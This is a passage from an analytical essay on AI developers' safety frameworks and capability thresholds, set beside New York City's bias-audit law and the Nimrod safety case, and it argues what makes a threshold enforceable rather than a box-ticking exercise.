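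Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use discretionary language for the most important decisions, such as whether to pause. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". No company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. Yet Anterola and colleagues report that METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks it compared. METR counted clauses, while Stelling and colleagues judged how firmly each company had committed itself. A regulator that checked only for a halting clause would also be ticking a box, because the clause could leave the decision to the company's discretion.

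No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. None gave a firm figure for its protections against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both removed specific commitments. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration of progress, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. The new version mentions only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Without the doubling example, outsiders have much less basis for arguing about whether a measured speedup, like the factor of 1.9 METR estimated at Anthropic, is close enough to the threshold.

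xAI's change is more awkward. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI may have concluded that the draft thresholds were badly designed, and nothing public shows that Grok 4 prompted the change. But xAI gave no clear justification, so an outsider can't distinguish a correction from a retreat.

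Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores have limits. They rate documents, so they underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. The criteria also give credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything. The scorecard is therefore itself subject to Goodhart's law. If investors or regulators began to rely on it, the easiest way for a company to raise its score would be to write a better document. The researchers disclose that their employer, the nonprofit SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which placed third. Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still included the broader promise to pause.

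### A number that nobody can measure

Putting a number in a threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone can apply it. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is one of the few quantitative thresholds that Stelling and colleagues found. A model reaches it by producing a "generational" improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The company must be able to sustain that pace for "several months".

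OpenAI gives a precise fraction but doesn't define a generation or explain how to establish that two improvements are equivalent. If "several" means three months, the company would make 15 months of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before the threshold applied. If it means six, the figure is 30 months.

Measuring the speedup would be difficult too. With the same relative uncertainty as METR's estimate for Anthropic, an estimate of exactly 5 would have a confidence interval from about 3.9 to 7.4. A company that waited for the whole interval to exceed 5 could carry on until its estimate reached about 6.3. OpenAI's framework has an alternative trigger, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but it includes no test for one.

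OpenAI could fix much of this by specifying the measure, the length of the period and the person who decides. The threshold would still be imperfect, but an evaluator could at least establish that a model had crossed it.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, shows how a law can require a measurement without requiring any particular result. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. The audit reports selection ratios like those used in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one whose tool has a ratio of 1, provided that it publishes the figure.

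For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but nobody can know how many of those employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it didn't. The researchers call a missing audit "null compliance",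 because it may mean that the employer is breaking the law, that it uses no tool the law covers, or that the students couldn't find the page.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the available tools, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

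Selective publication could explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If half of the 40 employers with good results publish them, and only one of the 60 with bad results does, the public sees 20 good reports and one bad one. The researchers couldn't show that this had happened, but employers had a reason to withhold bad results. Not publishing could bring a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, while publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

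The city did little to change that calculation. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. City staff had a formal enforcement workbook and access to the city's technology office, but hadn't used either.

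The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's finding of significant enforcement gaps. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Such a study might have been useful to the city before it designed the audits.

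The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. That may have protected applicants from a biased tool or left the decision to a biased manager whom nobody audits.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

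The aircraft had a safety case, the kind of structured argument that some respondents to the threshold survey wanted from AI developers. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team prepared it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. They finished in March 2005, about 18 months before the accident.

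In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the RAF Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the task became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

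Even thirty years without an accident is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a fatal fire. That record makes a rate above one fatal fire per 100,000 hours unlikely, but that rate is 10,000 times the limit the FAA applies to a catastrophic failure condition in a civil aircraft. A few months without a disaster after an AI model's release are far weaker evidence, but a developer that wants to release the next model will find them just as reassuring.

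Lord Cullen, a judge who led earlier accident inquiries, had described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The Nimrod team was trying to document a conclusion it already believed. It had an independent adviser, a long timetable and a large budget, so these are not enough to stop a threshold from becoming a box-ticking exercise if nobody involved expects to find anything wrong.

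### Are weak thresholds better than none?

A weak threshold can still be useful, because to apply it a company has to hire people who can test models, decide who receives the results and rehearse what happens next. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model, which was the strongest part of their decision-making. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it announced restrictions the next day. It probably could not have acted that quickly without a framework already in place.

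Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant for internal learning, because nobody yet knows which practices work. They take no position on whether a framework should also be used to hold the company to account, but they note that loose wording may be more worrying to people who use it that way. California uses frameworks for accountability through SB 53, and investors may too when they judge a company by its framework.

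Publishing a framework lets outsiders check a company's conduct against it and spot later changes, even when the wording is weak. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of ignoring its framework only because the framework was public. Researchers noticed what xAI had removed from its framework because they could compare the two versions. Companies can also borrow commitments from one another. Naver promises to test its models every three months or whenever their performance grows sixfold, and G42 promises annual external audits, so a larger rival can't easily claim that such commitments are impractical.

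Some of these promises may be easy to make, however. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers had the highest score. A company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous capability can promise strict rules it never expects to apply.

The Nimrod case is the best argument against settling for weak thresholds. The aircraft's safety case built a routine and a record, but it also reassured people who should have been worried. Without it, they would at least have known that nobody had checked. A weak threshold is therefore useful as long as everyone treats it as unfinished, but it can do harm once a company or government cites it as proof that a model is safe.

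Common minimum thresholds would remove some of the weakness. Anterola and colleagues want a shared minimum and a shared procedure for measuring it, with companies free to be stricter. A developer could then no longer define "sufficient uplift" to suit itself or pick the easiest test. But if every company has to pass the same test, they all have a reason to train for it, which makes Goodhart's law a bigger problem. Competition might also lead every company to aim for the minimum. And in biology, where thresholds matter most, setting a shared number is not yet possible.

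### What separates a working threshold from a paper one

A threshold works only if some result would count as a breach and people can recognise that result. That result need not be a number. OpenAI's Critical definition for cybersecurity is in words, but it describes things a model either can or can't do, such as building attacks on unknown flaws without human help. Once Astra had found and used two such flaws, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the model was nowhere near the threshold. The company's self-improvement threshold contains a number but is much easier to dispute. New York City requires exact ratios but doesn't treat any ratio as a breach.

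It also matters who decides whether a rule applies. New York City left this to employers, and almost all of those that replied to the researchers decided that its rule didn't apply to them. OpenAI similarly decided that certain safeguards in its framework didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, because it read the framework as requiring them only for models with long-range autonomy. SB 53 does better on this point because it selects developers by training compute and revenue, which an outsider with access to the records can check.

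To limit the effect of Goodhart's law, evaluators need tests that the company hasn't been able to prepare for. OpenAI built such a test for Astra from flaws that had only just become public. Fresh tests make it harder to compare one model with the next, but evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping some old questions and adding new ones each time.

Someone competent should also repeat part of the work. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same published audits as the city's staff and found 17 times as many potential problems. But the reviewer has to assess the danger as well as the document. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy limited its promised outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so reviewers could confirm that the company had followed every step even if its threshold was far too high. METR's access in 2026 is more useful because it allows METR to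 examine whether the company's conclusion is right.

A company must also be better off reporting a bad result than hiding it. In New York City, the opposite could be true for employers. Lawmakers could correct this by making the penalty for a missing audit larger than the likely cost of an unfavourable one, or by giving some legal protection to an employer that publishes a poor ratio and promptly fixes the tool. AI developers may also have a reason to hide bad results, because their frankest disclosures tend to attract the most criticism.

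A threshold doesn't help if the result arrives after the decision it was meant to inform. OpenAI restricted some work on Astra 25 days before it formally rated the model, while there was still work to restrict. The company's self-improvement threshold is much worse on timing, because the acceleration has to last for several months before the threshold is met. By then OpenAI could already have built the more capable models that the threshold was supposed to make it reconsider.
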